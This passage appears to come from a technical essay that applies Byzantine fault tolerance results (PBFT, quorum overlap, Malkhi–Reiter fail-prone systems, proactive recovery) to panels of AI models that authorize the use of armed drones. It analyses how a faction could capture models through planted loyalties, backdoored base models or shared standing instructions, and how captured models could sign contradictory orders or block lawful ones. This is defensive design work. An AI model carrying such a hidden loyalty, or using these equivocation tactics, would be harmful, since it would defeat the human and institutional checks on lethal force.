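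Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied two versions of *partial synchrony*, in which a network's timing is only partly reliable. In the first, messages may arrive late or not at all for an unknown period, after which they always arrive within a known time. In the second, the delay always has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. The participants must never reach contradictory decisions, however bad the delays, but they need to reach a decision only once the network has recovered.

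Under these conditions, agreement again requires n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures. If delays could continue without limit, no fixed procedure could guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault were a single crashed machine.

An example with six models, numbered 1 to 6, shows why signatures don't help. The faction has captured models 3 and 4. The panel can't require more than four endorsements, because the captured pair might stay silent and a legitimate order would then get only four. The faction delays all messages between models 1 and 2 on one side and models 5 and 6 on the other. Models 1 and 2 endorse the order to protect the assembly, 5 and 6 endorse the order to clear it, and 3 and 4 sign both, so each order has the four valid signatures it needs.

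If models 1 and 2 had to wait for replies from 5 and 6 before endorsing an order, two captured models could block every order by never replying. Models 1 and 2 cannot tell whether 5 and 6 are captured or their messages are just delayed. The delayed messages eventually show that models 3 and 4 signed both orders, but by then the drones have acted on both. The proof by Dwork and colleagues also uses two honest groups whose messages to each other arrive too late.

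### Deriving the rule from overlapping quorums

The same limit follows from counting the models that two quorums share. Two quorums of k models from a panel of n have 2k members in total, counting shared models twice, so they share at least 2k − n models. For example, two quorums of five from a panel of seven share at least three models.

An honest model never endorses two contradictory orders. If both orders are to reach k endorsements, every model in the overlap must therefore be captured. A panel that withstands f captures needs an overlap of at least f + 1 models, so that at least one of them is honest:

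2k − n ≥ f + 1.

The captured models must also be unable to block a legitimate order, which as before requires

k ≤ n − f.

The first condition gives 2k ≥ n + f + 1, and the second gives 2k ≤ 2n − 2f. Both can hold only if n + f + 1 ≤ 2n − 2f, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

When n is exactly 3f + 1, the only threshold that works is k = 2f + 1. That means three endorsements out of four for one captured model, and five out of seven for two. On a larger panel, k must be at least (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. Pease and colleagues used this counting argument in 1980 to show that any two sets with more than (n + f)/2 members each must share an honest member.

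The condition also protects against a forced order. Because k is at least 2f + 1, a faction that has captured f models would need at least f + 1 more to authorize an order by itself.

A designer can again choose unequal tolerances. To withstand *a* captures by a faction seeking contradictory authorizations and *b* captures by one seeking to block an action, a panel needs *n* ≥ *a* + 2*b* + 1 models. Seven models with *k* = 5 withstand two captures of either kind. With *k* = 6, they withstand four captures aimed at contradictory authorizations but only one aimed at blocking. Withstanding each additional blocking capture requires two more models, as in the *Pirateship* ledger.

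### How PBFT uses the overlap

The best-known protocol built on this arithmetic is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. It keeps 3f + 1 copies of a service in agreement about which requests to carry out and in what sequence. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, describe how it could work with AI models in place of the copies. One model acts as leader, and each decision goes through three phases:

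1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader proposes an order for the next numbered place in the sequence and sends it to all the other models.
2. **Prepare.** Each model tells the others which order it has received. If a model sees that 2f + 1 models, counting itself, have named the same order, it keeps their messages as a certificate.
3. **Commit.** Each model with a certificate announces that it is ready to commit. Once 2f + 1 models have announced this for the same order, the decision is final.

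Suppose a panel has seven models, and the leader and one other are captured. The leader sends the order to protect the assembly to three honest models and the order to clear it to the other two. Both captured models send prepare messages for both orders, so the first order gets five, which is enough for a certificate, and the second gets only four. Two certificates would take ten messages, but the five honest models can send only one each and the two captured models at most two each, for a total of nine.

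The leader could also divide the honest models so that neither order gets a certificate, or it could send nothing. The other models eventually stop waiting and choose a new leader. The commit phase is necessary because some model may have treated an order as final before the change of leader. The new leader must collect reports from 2f + 1 models. If an order had become final, 2f + 1 models must have announced that they held a certificate for it, and at least one honest model must be among both those that announced and those that reported. That model reports the certificate, and the new leader has to propose the same order again. If no model reports a certificate, the honest models can safely drop their earlier choice and consider another order.

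A gate on this kind of panel should therefore count signatures from the commit phase. A signature from the prepare phase is provisional, so an honest model may later sign a different order for the same place in the sequence.

PBFT was designed for servers that carry out any valid request, whereas the panel's models are supposed to judge whether an order is lawful. An honest model would have to refuse to prepare an order it considers unlawful, even if the leader proposed it properly. The protocol then prevents the panel from authorizing two orders for the same place in the sequence, but it cannot ensure that the authorized order is right.

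### Contradictory orders on a panel of seven

The overlap also gives the number of models, 2k − n, that a faction must capture to get two contradictory orders authorized, provided it can divide the uncaptured models between them. The table compares this with the numbers needed to force or block an action. The last column lists the most models a faction can capture without being able to do any of the three.

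| Rule | Captures to force | Captures to block | Captures for contradictory orders | Withstands in all respects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under a four-of-seven rule, a faction needs to capture only one model to get conflicting orders authorized. Three uncaptured models endorse the order to protect the assembly, the other three endorse the order to clear it, and the captured model endorses both. Under a five-of-seven rule, the faction needs to capture three models, with two uncaptured models endorsing each order. This difference is a much stronger reason to prefer five than the comparison of forcing and blocking alone. If the threshold is half the panel or less, the faction doesn't need to capture any models.

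Each uncaptured model endorses only orders that it considers lawful, which makes the group harder to divide. Both orders must look legitimate to the models that receive them. This could happen if two ministers each claim to be acting head of government, or if one group of models receives reports of gunmen outside the assembly and the other receives reports of a bomb inside. The faction also has to keep the two groups from comparing what they have received. It might cut the links between them for a few minutes, which may be easier than capturing three more models.

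The rule that an honest model endorses only one of two contradictory orders can deadlock the panel. Suppose four models receive the order to protect the assembly, three receive the order to clear it, and all seven endorse what they receive. Under a five-of-seven rule, neither order passes. The faction has blocked both orders without capturing any model, because each model has already used its vote. The panel therefore needs a safe way for models to change their votes, such as PBFT's change of leader. Withdrawing a signature is not enough, because the faction might already have a copy.

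### Which designs need the stronger rule

A single gate that decides on one isolated order needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, because a captured model has no second recipient to mislead.

Adding gates does not change this as long as there is only one order to decide on. A captured model could send its endorsement to some drones and not to others, so that some gates reach the threshold and others don't. But signed endorsements can be copied, so if every drone that has k signatures passes them on, the rest of the fleet can open its gates too, though perhaps later. The stronger rule becomes necessary when several gates may receive contradictory orders and can't rely on hearing from one another before they act, because each half of the fleet could then hold a complete and valid set of endorsements for a different order.

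Rival commanders are a problem even with one gate. Under a four-of-seven rule with one captured model, both commanders might present orders with four valid signatures. A gate that keeps a record could obey whichever order arrived first and reject the other, so the drones would not act on both. The panel would still need only 2f + 1 models, but the outcome would depend on which commander had the faster connection, and a faction could slow down its rival's. The panel needs 3f + 1 models to decide for itself which order stands.

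For an order and its cancellation, the overlap needed depends on what should happen when both exist. If k of n models must endorse the order and h must endorse the cancellation, the two groups share at least k + h − n models. With seven models, five needed for the order and three for the cancellation, the groups may share only one. A faction that has captured that model could have it endorse both documents, alongside four uncaptured models for the order and two others for the cancellation. The faction could then show the order to some drones and the cancellation to others.

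One way to deal with this is to let a halt override the order it refers to. Any drone that receives both then stops, and the panel can keep its low threshold for halting. But a drone that the faction has cut off from the halt will continue. Before an irreversible act such as firing a missile, a designer may want a guarantee that no valid cancellation exists, which requires k + h ≥ n + f + 1. If either threshold exceeded n − f, the captured models could block that decision, so the panel again needs at least 3f + 1 models. With seven models and two captures, both thresholds would have to be five, so stopping the drones would require as many models as starting them. A panel could use the low threshold to recall drones in flight and the high one to cancel a strike before launch.

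These conclusions assume that a faction can delay messages. If designers could guarantee that every message arrived on time, 2f + 1 models using Dolev and Strong's signed procedure would be enough to handle several gates, rival commanders and cancellations. It may be reasonable to assume on-time delivery on a fixed network inside one secure building, but that would be hard to defend for drones that depend on radio during an attempted coup.

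### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Designers can also return to 2f + 1 models by using hardware that prevents a captured model from signing contradictory orders. Each model would sign through a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds its key and a counter. The chip attaches the counter's current value to each signature and then increments it, so it never signs two orders under the same number. The faction can still choose which order a captured model signs, but it can't get both orders signed for the same place in the sequence. Protocols such as MinBFT use trusted components this way to reduce the number of machines.

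With the chips, even a captured model can sign only once per place, so any two quorums need to share only one model, which doesn't have to be honest. The condition 2k − n ≥ f + 1 therefore becomes 2k − n ≥ 1. Together with k ≤ n − f, this gives n ≥ 2f + 1. A four-of-seven panel can then withstand three captures, whereas without the chips one capture is enough to produce contradictory orders.

Each gate must handle messages in numerical order and refuse to act on number 13 until it knows what number 12 was. Otherwise, a captured model could sign the order to protect the assembly as number 12 and the order to clear it as number 13, and a drone that saw only number 13 could be misled. This rule lets a faction ground a drone by withholding an earlier message, at least until another drone or model supplies it.

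The chips also become a new target for attack. Someone who can reset a counter, copy a key or build a flaw into the chips can let a model equivocate again, and a four-of-seven panel would have no safety margin left if this happened to even one model in the overlap. A designer who doubts the chips could keep the five-of-seven rule and use the chips as an additional safeguard.

Cruder hardware solutions don't work. Lamport and colleagues considered connecting all the processors to one wire so that each would read the same value, but pointed out that a faulty device can put a weak signal on the wire, which some processors read as a zero and others as a one.

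### A proposal to run 3f + 1 AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt apply the theory directly to AI safety. They propose that several AI modules, ideally with different designs and from different vendors, should receive the same input and agree on each critical decision. To tolerate f faulty modules, they would run 3f + 1 of them and require 2f + 1 to agree. Their examples include self-driving cars and drone swarms, but the paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test the design on any of them.

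The paper's numbers are correct for four modules and one fault, because any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at least one of those is sound. Its example with five modules and one fault is inconsistent. The example first requires at least four modules to agree, but then allows a robot to act once "at least 3 (or 4) modules sign off".

Requiring three sign-offs out of five does not prevent contradictory decisions. Suppose module 3 is faulty. Modules 1 and 2 sign an instruction to brake, modules 4 and 5 sign an instruction to swerve, and module 3 signs both. Each instruction now has the required three signatures. If the brakes and the steering have separate controllers, each may receive a valid instruction that contradicts the other's.

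If four signatures are required, two conflicting instructions can't both be authorized. Together they would need eight signatures, but the four sound modules can supply only one each and the faulty one can supply two, for a total of six. One silent module can't block a decision, since four others remain. For five modules and one fault, four is therefore the only threshold that meets both conditions.

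The threshold of three comes from the formula 2f + 1, which is correct only for a panel of exactly 3f + 1 modules, and this panel is a different size. Four is the minimum if the modules' decisions may go to more than one recipient, though deVadoss and Artzt describe it as a precaution to be "safe under all races". They are right that one compromised module can't get a dangerous command executed by itself, because with either threshold the command would need at least two other signatures.

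deVadoss and Artzt also leave open whether the modules should exchange messages with each other or send their outputs to a dedicated voter, which affects how many modules are needed. If one secure voter counts signed outputs for each decision separately, three modules with a threshold of two can tolerate one fault, and the fourth is unnecessary. deVadoss and Artzt mention a two-out-of-three voter as a faster option that might weaken fault tolerance. It weakens fault tolerance if the modules have to agree among themselves or instruct several devices, but not if they report to a single voter. They estimate that tolerating one fault takes four times the computation of a single module, so a designer who can rely on one voter would save a quarter of that computation.

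## When one act of subversion captures several models

A five-of-seven rule withstands two captured models. But if one company trained three of the seven, one disloyal executive there could capture all three and exceed that limit. In 2022, thieves robbed Ronin, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, after getting four of the five signatures they needed from one company. The number f should therefore count successful acts of subversion rather than models. A *capture unit* is a set of models that one such act captures together, and a designer has to identify these units before choosing n and k.

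### What one act can capture

Models from the same developer are the most obvious group that one act of subversion could capture. Someone who can plant a secret loyalty in a company's training process can plant it in every model the company supplies. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.

Two vendors may sell versions of the same underlying model. If both start from one published base model and train it further for military use, a hidden trigger in the base could survive in both products. The faction would then need to subvert only the base model, even though the government has two suppliers.

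A hosting provider can subvert several models without interfering with their training. It can shut down every model on its servers, which may be enough to block an order. If the signing keys are also on those servers, it can sign in the models' names. Keeping the keys in separate chips helps, but the provider might still alter the text sent to a model or the model's answer.

A contractor that fine-tunes all seven models on the law governing domestic deployments could capture the whole panel by teaching each model the same exception. This may be even easier for whoever writes the models' standing instructions. If one document tells every model what counts as a lawful order, a sentence saying that the defence minister's word settles the matter in an emergency would give the minister all seven votes without any hacking or retraining. No threshold helps when one act of subversion can capture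 the entire panel. The work has to be divided, for example by having each vendor write its own instructions from the published law.

It is often unclear whether two models belong to the same unit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of AI validators for changes to cloud infrastructure, and treats validators from one model family as likely to fail together unless test data show otherwise. The paper is mainly about shared mistakes, but the presumption makes even more sense for capture, because two models with the same hidden loyalty could disagree on a thousand routine orders. Low correlation in tests therefore wouldn't show that they were independent.

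The Pentagon has agreements with eight AI companies, so it could probably find several developers easily, but it may be much harder to find several that share no base model, host or contractor. This is particularly true on classified networks, where the same operators might run all the models.

### From a number to a list of sets

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied servers that each store a copy of some data, which users read and write by contacting a quorum. They replaced the limit f with a *fail-prone system*, a list of sets of servers chosen so that one set contains all the servers that are actually faulty. The sets can differ in size and overlap. As examples of servers that could share a set, they mention servers under one administrator, which an attacker might capture together, and servers with identical hardware and software, which an attacker might break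 into in the same way.

For signed data, their design requires that, whichever set on the list fails, at least one quorum contains none of the failed servers. It also requires that no set on the list contain the whole overlap between any two quorums. Quorums that meet both requirements exist exactly when no three sets on the list together cover all the servers.

Let X, Y and Z be three sets on the list. The models in X might all fall silent, so the models outside X must be able to authorize an order by themselves. The same is true of the models outside Y. These two groups share only the models outside both X and Y. If Z contains all of the shared models, then X, Y and Z cover the whole panel, and a faction that captures Z can have each shared model sign two contradictory orders. If no three sets on the list cover the panel, at least one shared model is always honest and signs only one of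 the orders.

The faction in this argument captures only Z. The models in X and Y may all be honest, but the faction delays the messages between them.

If the list contains every possible group of f models, three groups can cover up to 3f models, so the condition becomes the familiar n ≥ 3f + 1. If the data is unsigned, so that a faulty server can alter it undetectably, Malkhi and Reiter require that no four sets cover all the servers, which corresponds to n ≥ 4f + 1.

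A single gate deciding on one isolated order needs only the condition that no two sets of models, each of which could be captured by one act of subversion, together include every model on the panel. Let X and Y be two such sets. The models outside X must be able to release force without X. If Y contains all of them, a faction that captures Y can release force on its own. When the sets are all the groups of f models, the condition becomes n ≥ 2f + 1, where n is the number of models on the panel.

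Cryptographers found the same two conditions while working on a different problem. *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) studies participants who compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private. An *adversary structure* lists the sets of participants that may cheat together. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) summarizes the results, which date from 1997. If the cheaters only eavesdrop, no two of these sets may together include every participant, and if they can misbehave in any way, no three may. The weaker condition is again enough against active cheaters if there is a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everybody, and if the participants accept a negligible chance of error. These theorems don't apply directly to the panel, which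 doesn't need to keep its inputs private, but they support the earlier conclusion that the stronger rule is needed largely because participants can tell different people different things.

With a small panel, a designer can check the condition by hand or with a short program, since ten sets give only 120 combinations of three. The check is worthwhile because overlapping sets can make a panel less safe than it looks. Suppose four developers supply one model each, but one company hosts two of the models. The hosted pair and each of the other two models form three sets that together cover the panel. Under a three-of-four rule, the host could block every order by switching off its servers.

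### Seven models from three vendors

Now suppose that vendor A supplies three of the seven models, while vendors B and C supply two each. Under a five-of-seven rule, a faction that captures A can block any order, because only four other models remain. It can also get contradictory orders authorized if B's models endorse one and C's models endorse the other, since A's three votes give each order the five it needs. If it captures B or C as well as A, it has five votes and can force an action alone. If it captures only B or only C, it has two votes, too few to do any of these things.

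Lowering the threshold to four prevents A from blocking an order by itself. The panel then withstands the capture of any one vendor, provided there is a single gate and only one order to decide. If there are rival orders and messages are unreliable, a four-of-seven rule lets a single captured model cause the panel to approve conflicting orders.

No other voting rule solves this problem. If the panel must be able to act when C is silent, A and B must be enough to authorize an order. If it must be able to act when B is silent, A and C must be enough. A captured A can then join B in authorizing one order and C in authorizing the opposite. The same argument applies if B or C is captured instead. Because the three vendors supply all the models on the panel, Byzantine agreement cannot withstand a faction that can capture whichever vendor it chooses. The vendors are in the same position as Lamport's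 three generals, however many models each supplies.

Four independent vendors with one vote each can withstand the capture of any one of them if k = 3. Malkhi and Reiter give a general version of this solution for a network of local clusters, at most one of which is faulty at a time. They treat each cluster as a single "super-element" and require a quorum to include (m + 2)/2 of the m clusters, rounded up, which is three out of four.

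The table shows the fewest vendors a faction must capture under several arrangements, assuming that each vendor is a separate capture unit. The figures for contradictory orders also assume that the faction can divide the honest models as it likes.

| Vendors and models | Rule | To force | To block | For contradictory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vendors with 3, 2 and 2 models | 4 of 7 models | 2 | 2 | 1 |
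| Three vendors with 3, 2 and 2 models | 5 of 7 models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four vendors with 1 model each | 3 of 4 models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Five vendors with 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 models | 4 of 5 vendors | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Seven vendors with 1 model each | 5 of 7 models | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Four models from four vendors are therefore better protected against capture than seven models from three. To withstand any two acts of subversion, a panel needs seven separate units, because three pairs can include every unit in a panel of six. The seven-model panel with k = 5 meets this standard only if no two of its models share a developer, host or anything else that a faction could subvert in one act.

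*Multi-party computation* (Hirt, 2001) describes a tradeoff that the five-vendor arrangement illustrates. A system can tolerate some groups of cheats larger than the usual limit if it stops tolerating certain groups within the limit. Seven models can normally withstand any two captures. When the gate counts vendors instead of models, the panel withstands the capture of all three models from the largest vendor, but the captured models of two small vendors can block an order. No ordinary threshold would fully protect against the largest vendor. With k = 5, its three captured models could block orders alone, and with k = 4, they could produce contradictory ones.

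A vendor with several models but only one vote needs a rule for casting that vote. Fitzi and colleagues build secure systems by replacing one participant with a group that runs its own protocol and acts as a single participant. A vendor with three models could similarly require two of them to agree. A thief with one model's key then couldn't cast the vendor's vote, but someone who subverted the vendor's training process still could.

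### Weighted votes and limits on each vendor

A government might want to keep all its models but give their votes different weights. Let W be the total weight, T the weight needed to release force, and u the weight of the heaviest capture unit. The other units must be able to act without that one, so T can be at most W − u. Two quorums share a weight of at least 2T − W, which must be greater than u if the shared models are to include an honest one. Both conditions can hold only if

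W > 3u.

Each capture unit must therefore hold less than a third of the total weight. For a single gate and an isolated order, less than half is enough. With three vendors, at least one must hold a third or more of the weight, so no set of weights makes the panel with vendors A, B and C safe against contradictory orders.

Limiting the votes counted from each vendor leads to the same result. Suppose the gate counts at most two endorsements from any vendor and needs four of a possible six. If A is captured, it can now neither force an action nor block one. But if B casts its two votes for one order and C casts its two for the other, A can still get both authorized by adding its two votes to each.

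He and Yu multiply each approving vote by the validator's authority in the field and by a score for how reliable its judgement seems, and they require a higher total for riskier changes. They also limit how many validators may come from one model family. In tests on 500 infrastructure scenarios, their system reduced the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3%. These figures measure the effect of the whole design, so we can't tell from them how much the family limits contributed.

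Weights based on past performance could help a faction, however. A model with a secret loyalty might vote correctly for years and gain authority that its master could use during a coup. A fixed limit on each vendor's weight, regardless of its record, would reduce this danger. He and Yu's design also gives some specialist validators a veto when they are confident that a change is unsafe. A faction that captured a model with such a veto on the panel could block an order through that model alone.

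### Captures that accumulate over time

A patient faction could capture one vendor this year and another the next. A limit on how many units it controls at once is realistic only if something undoes the earlier captures. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) modelled an attacker that can infect only a fraction of a network's machines at any moment, but can move between them until it has infected every one. Whenever the attacker leaves a machine, the machine restarts from a clean, read-only copy of its program. The network can stay secure indefinitely if recovery keeps pace with infection.

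Castro and Liskov applied this idea to copies of a service in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*. Their system restores copies without waiting for evidence of a fault. It tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within a short *window of vulnerability*. This suits the panel because a captured model may show no sign of it before the decisive vote.

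Suppose a faction needs two months to capture each model, and every model is its own capture unit. If technicians restore each model every three months, the faction never controls more than two at once, and a five-of-seven rule can withstand two captured models. If they restore each model only once a year, the faction could control five after ten months and force an action.

Sousa, Bessani and colleagues (2007) note in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* that scheduled recovery works only if it is faster than the assumed rate of new faults, so designers have to guess in advance how quickly an attacker will cause them. They add a way for healthy machines to trigger the recovery of one they suspect. On the panel, a faction might misuse this to take honest models offline. Requiring f + 1 models to support each recovery request would ensure that at least one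 honest model shared the suspicion.

Restoring a model also takes it out of service, and a five-of-seven rule cannot withstand two captures while a model is missing. If u models are out of service at once, the earlier limit for outages, k ≤ n − f − u, and the overlap condition together require n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1. A panel that must withstand two captures while one model is being restored therefore needs nine models, with k = 6.

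More seriously, restoration requires a clean copy. Restoring a model from its original can repair a hacked server or altered weights, but it can't remove a loyalty planted in training, because the original already contains it. A newer model from the same developer may have inherited the loyalty too. The number of captured developers can therefore grow for as long as their models and those models' descendants stay on the panel, and frequent restarts don't reduce it.

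Ostrovsky and Yung assume the hardware that restarts each machine is trustworthy. If one office supplied the clean copies for all seven models, that office could replace the whole panel during routine maintenance.

### Who can change the panel

A faction that can replace, retrain or remove models doesn't need to capture the existing ones. The gate in He and Yu's paper accepts votes only from validators in a fixed copy of a registry, and it ignores any keys that arrive with the votes. It also recalculates which validators should have voted, so a dishonest vote collector can't select a friendly group. These protections assume nobody has tampered with the registry. Someone who could edit the registry might enter seven keys of their own and authorize any order they liked.

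Replacing a model, like expelling one, should therefore need at least as many endorsements as force does. If force took five endorsements and a replacement took only four, a faction with four captured models could replace an honest model with one of its own and reach five. If both take five, a faction that can replace a model could already have authorized force. Retraining a model or rewriting its standing instructions should count as replacing it, since either can change how it votes.

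This strictness makes a captured vendor hard to remove. If investigators discover that vendor A is disloyal, its three models can refuse to endorse their own replacement, leaving only four votes in favour. One solution would be to let four models replace others if a court agrees. A faction with four captured models would then still need the court's agreement. The executive shouldn't be able to change this arrangement alone because, as Forethought warns, a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

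The capture units can also change while the list of models stays the same. If one of four vendors buys another, or two of them move to the same host, four units become three, and a three-of-four rule no longer withstands the capture of any one unit. The gate couldn't detect this because all the signatures would still be valid, so someone would have to check ownership and hosting regularly. When He and Yu's system can't assemble a varied enough group of validators, it rejects the proposed change or refers it elsewhere. If the gate rejected orders in the same situation, the drones would stay grounded until the panel was diverse again. A faction that wanted them grounded might then only need to get two vendors onto the same host.

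## Models that judge wrongly without being captured

All the thresholds so far depend on uncaptured models recognising an illegitimate order and refusing it. If a forged video persuades five uncaptured models to endorse such an order, each has still followed the protocol by signing one order and sending the same signature to every gate. Byzantine agreement doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to make participants reach the same decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

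### What a validity condition promises

Participants could always agree by ignoring the evidence and answering "no" every time. To exclude this, definitions of Byzantine agreement include a *validity* condition, which links the decision to participants' initial views. *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (2026) gives the usual version, which requires all honest participants to decide on a value if they all start with it. The condition applies only when the honest participants start out unanimous, so if six honest models consider an order unlawful and a seventh honest model considers it lawful, either decision satisfies the condition.

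Even this modest condition requires more than twice as many participants as captured ones, with or without signatures. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves this with a split vote. If two of four models vote yes, two vote no, and up to two may be captured, either pair could be the honest one. Because each pair is unanimous, the decision would have to match both pairs' votes, which is impossible.

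A protocol can offer a stronger guarantee when the honest participants disagree. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a view on a yes-or-no question is certain to win only if the honest participants who share it make up more than half of the whole group. If seven models first use the generals' procedure to establish a common list of votes and then follow the majority, any four honest models who agree will win, because the other three can't outvote them. Three are not enough, because a rule that guaranteed victory to any three would have to satisfy both sides when the models split three to four.

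None of these conditions requires the models' judgments to be correct. If all seven honest models mistakenly consider an order lawful, the usual validity condition requires the panel to authorize it.

Some protocols add an outside test, such as whether a payment carries a valid signature, and consider only proposals that pass. This works when every participant can run the same test and get the same answer. No such test can establish whether the evidence justifies sending armed drones into a capital. He and Yu study panels that approximate one with the judgement of several models. They call a wrong judgement by a model that follows the protocol an *epistemic fault*. If enough models make the same wrong judgement, they can authorize an illegitimate order, whereas the usual result of scattered errors is that a legitimate order fails.

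### Thresholds that allow for honest error

He and Yu's model uses two numbers in addition to f. Under the design's assumptions, e is the largest number of uncaptured models that could endorse the same illegitimate order, and u is the largest number of uncaptured models that could fail to endorse a legitimate one, whether they refuse it, abstain, answer too late or misread it. Captured models count only towards f.

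An illegitimate order can collect f endorsements from captured models and e from mistaken ones, so the threshold must be higher than their sum:

k ≥ f + e + 1.

A legitimate order can lose f endorsements from captured models and u from the others. The rest must be able to reach the threshold:

k ≤ n − f − u.

To rule out contradictory authorizations, any two quorums must still share at least f + 1 models:

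2k ≥ n + f + 1.

Honest error doesn't affect this last condition. A mistaken model may endorse the wrong one of two contradictory orders, but it endorses only one, so it can't help both pass. The software that signs for each model can enforce this by refusing to sign twice for the same place in the sequence, whatever the model outputs.

A threshold that meets all three conditions exists if n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1. Without honest error, the second inequality reduces to the classical rule, n ≥ 3f + 1. A single gate deciding on one isolated order has to satisfy only the first inequality.

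He and Yu work through an example with seven models, where f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1. The threshold k must be at least four to stop an illegitimate order and at least five to prevent contradictory ones. It can't exceed five, because only five endorsements of a legitimate order are certain to arrive. So k must be five, which is one more than stopping an illegitimate order requires, and the system can therefore tolerate a third mistaken endorsement.

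With four models, no threshold works when one is captured (f = 1) and another judges wrongly (u = 1), even though four satisfy the classical rule for one captured model. Preventing contradictory orders requires k = 3, but if the captured model and the mistaken one both refuse a legitimate order, only two endorsements remain. Tolerating both faults requires six models, with k = 4.

The five-of-seven panel has the same weakness. It withstands two captured models only if every other model endorses every legitimate order. The table shows how much honest error the panel can tolerate as the number of captured models rises.

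| Captured models | Mistaken endorsements withstood | Missing endorsements withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

A missing endorsement has the same effect as a model that is out of service for restoration, so tolerating one missing endorsement and two captured models again requires nine models, with k = 6. That panel can also tolerate three mistaken endorsements.

A cruder method counts mistaken models as captured and applies the classical rule to the total, which gives n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. With one captured model and two mistaken ones, this rule requires ten models, whereas six are enough under He and Yu's conditions, even with one endorsement missing. He and Yu describe the cruder rule as deliberately pessimistic.

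Their example uses invented values of e and u to compare seven validators drawn from three model families with seven copies of one model. The copies, for which they assume e = 5 and u = 2, would need a threshold of seven to stop illegitimate orders and at most four to let legitimate ones through, so no threshold works. But if one act of subversion can capture a whole family, the diverse panel has no workable threshold either, for the same reason as the panel with three vendors.

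### Endorsing the same order

The gate can add endorsements together only if they refer to the same order, evidence and rules, so He and Yu attach a digital fingerprint of all three to each vote. This prevents someone from combining two endorsements based on one set of reports with three based on another. However, it can also split the vote between requests that mean the same thing. In their cloud-computing example, two requests grant identical access to a file store but have different fingerprints because they list the details in a different sequence. A program can prevent this by putting every request into a standard form before fingerprinting it.

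The opposite mistake is more dangerous for the panel. Five models might endorse the same text, "secure the government quarter", while three read it as including the assembly building and two as excluding it. The gate would count five endorsements and let the drones enter the assembly, although only three models had approved that. An order should therefore give coordinates, times and permitted weapons in terms that every model and every drone interprets the same way.

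Even a precise and lawful order can end badly if the drones malfunction or the situation changes. He and Yu distinguish between whether an approval is correct and whether carrying it out is safe. A correct approval guarantees safety only if the models' test covers everything that matters for safety.

### Why votes alone cannot prove that an order is legitimate

A faction could stage an attack on parliament well enough to give the models the same video, police reports and request for drones that they would receive in a real attack by gunmen. The models would have no information that distinguishes the two cases, so they may well vote the same way in both. The gate would then receive the same signatures, so if it opens for the real attack, it also opens for the staged one.

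He and Yu generalize this argument to any rule that depends only on who voted and how, including rules with higher thresholds or weighted votes. If honest models can err without limit, every such rule either accepts an illegitimate order in some situation or never accepts any order.

This result means that a unanimous vote does not prove legitimacy, however many models take part. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the models would be wrong. A human general with the same video and reports would face the same difficulty.

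### Errors with a common cause

Five uncaptured models will almost never err on the same order if their errors are independent, but they may share a weakness. A *common-mode event* is a single cause that makes several uncaptured models err in the same way at once. Suppose five of the seven are copies of one model, and one illegitimate order in a thousand comes with a forgery that fools that model. The five copies can open the gate by themselves, so the panel fails on at least one illegitimate order in a thousand.

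He and Yu prove that a wrongful authorization is at least as likely as such an event if there are enough affected models to reach the threshold. Adding copies doesn't lower this minimum, so a panel of seventy copies with a threshold of fifty would still wrongly authorize at least one in a thousand illegitimate orders.

A designer can avoid this minimum by keeping each group of similar models too small to reach the threshold. If some models are captured, the groups must be smaller still, because the captured models supply some of the endorsements. Under a five-of-seven rule with two captured models, three mistaken endorsements are enough to authorize force, so no more than two of the uncaptured models should share a weakness.

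Measuring how often each pair of models errs together doesn't show how often all of them do. Suppose three models each wrongly endorse half of a set of hard cases, and each pair errs together on a quarter of them, as independent models would. These figures are consistent with all three erring together on a quarter of the cases or on none, and those shared errors are the cases where a rule requiring all three to agree would fail.

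### Grounding the decision outside the panel

Votes can't establish legitimacy by themselves, so He and Yu require at least one other source of assurance: a fixed test that always gives the right answer, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a reliable limit on how many honest models will err together.

A fixed test could cover part of the panel's task. A simple program can check that an order is signed by an official with the power to issue it, stays within a permitted area and expires by a set time. This check isn't affected by forged video, but it also can't establish whether an attack is real. A trusted verifier might be a court, or an officer at the assembly who confirms what is happening. But if every order needs that confirmation, a faction can block force by capturing the verifier alone, whatever the value of k.

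Independent evidence might come from cameras and guards under parliament's control, with no connection to the defence ministry. He and Yu warn that one poisoned source can cause models that would otherwise reason differently to err together. If all seven models rely on the ministry's video feed, replacing two of them with models from other companies may help less than adding a second feed from outside the ministry.

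The fourth source of assurance is the number e, on which He and Yu's thresholds depend. A designer has to estimate e, along with u, from tests, because He and Yu don't derive e from theory.

### Estimating the errors, and choosing the case

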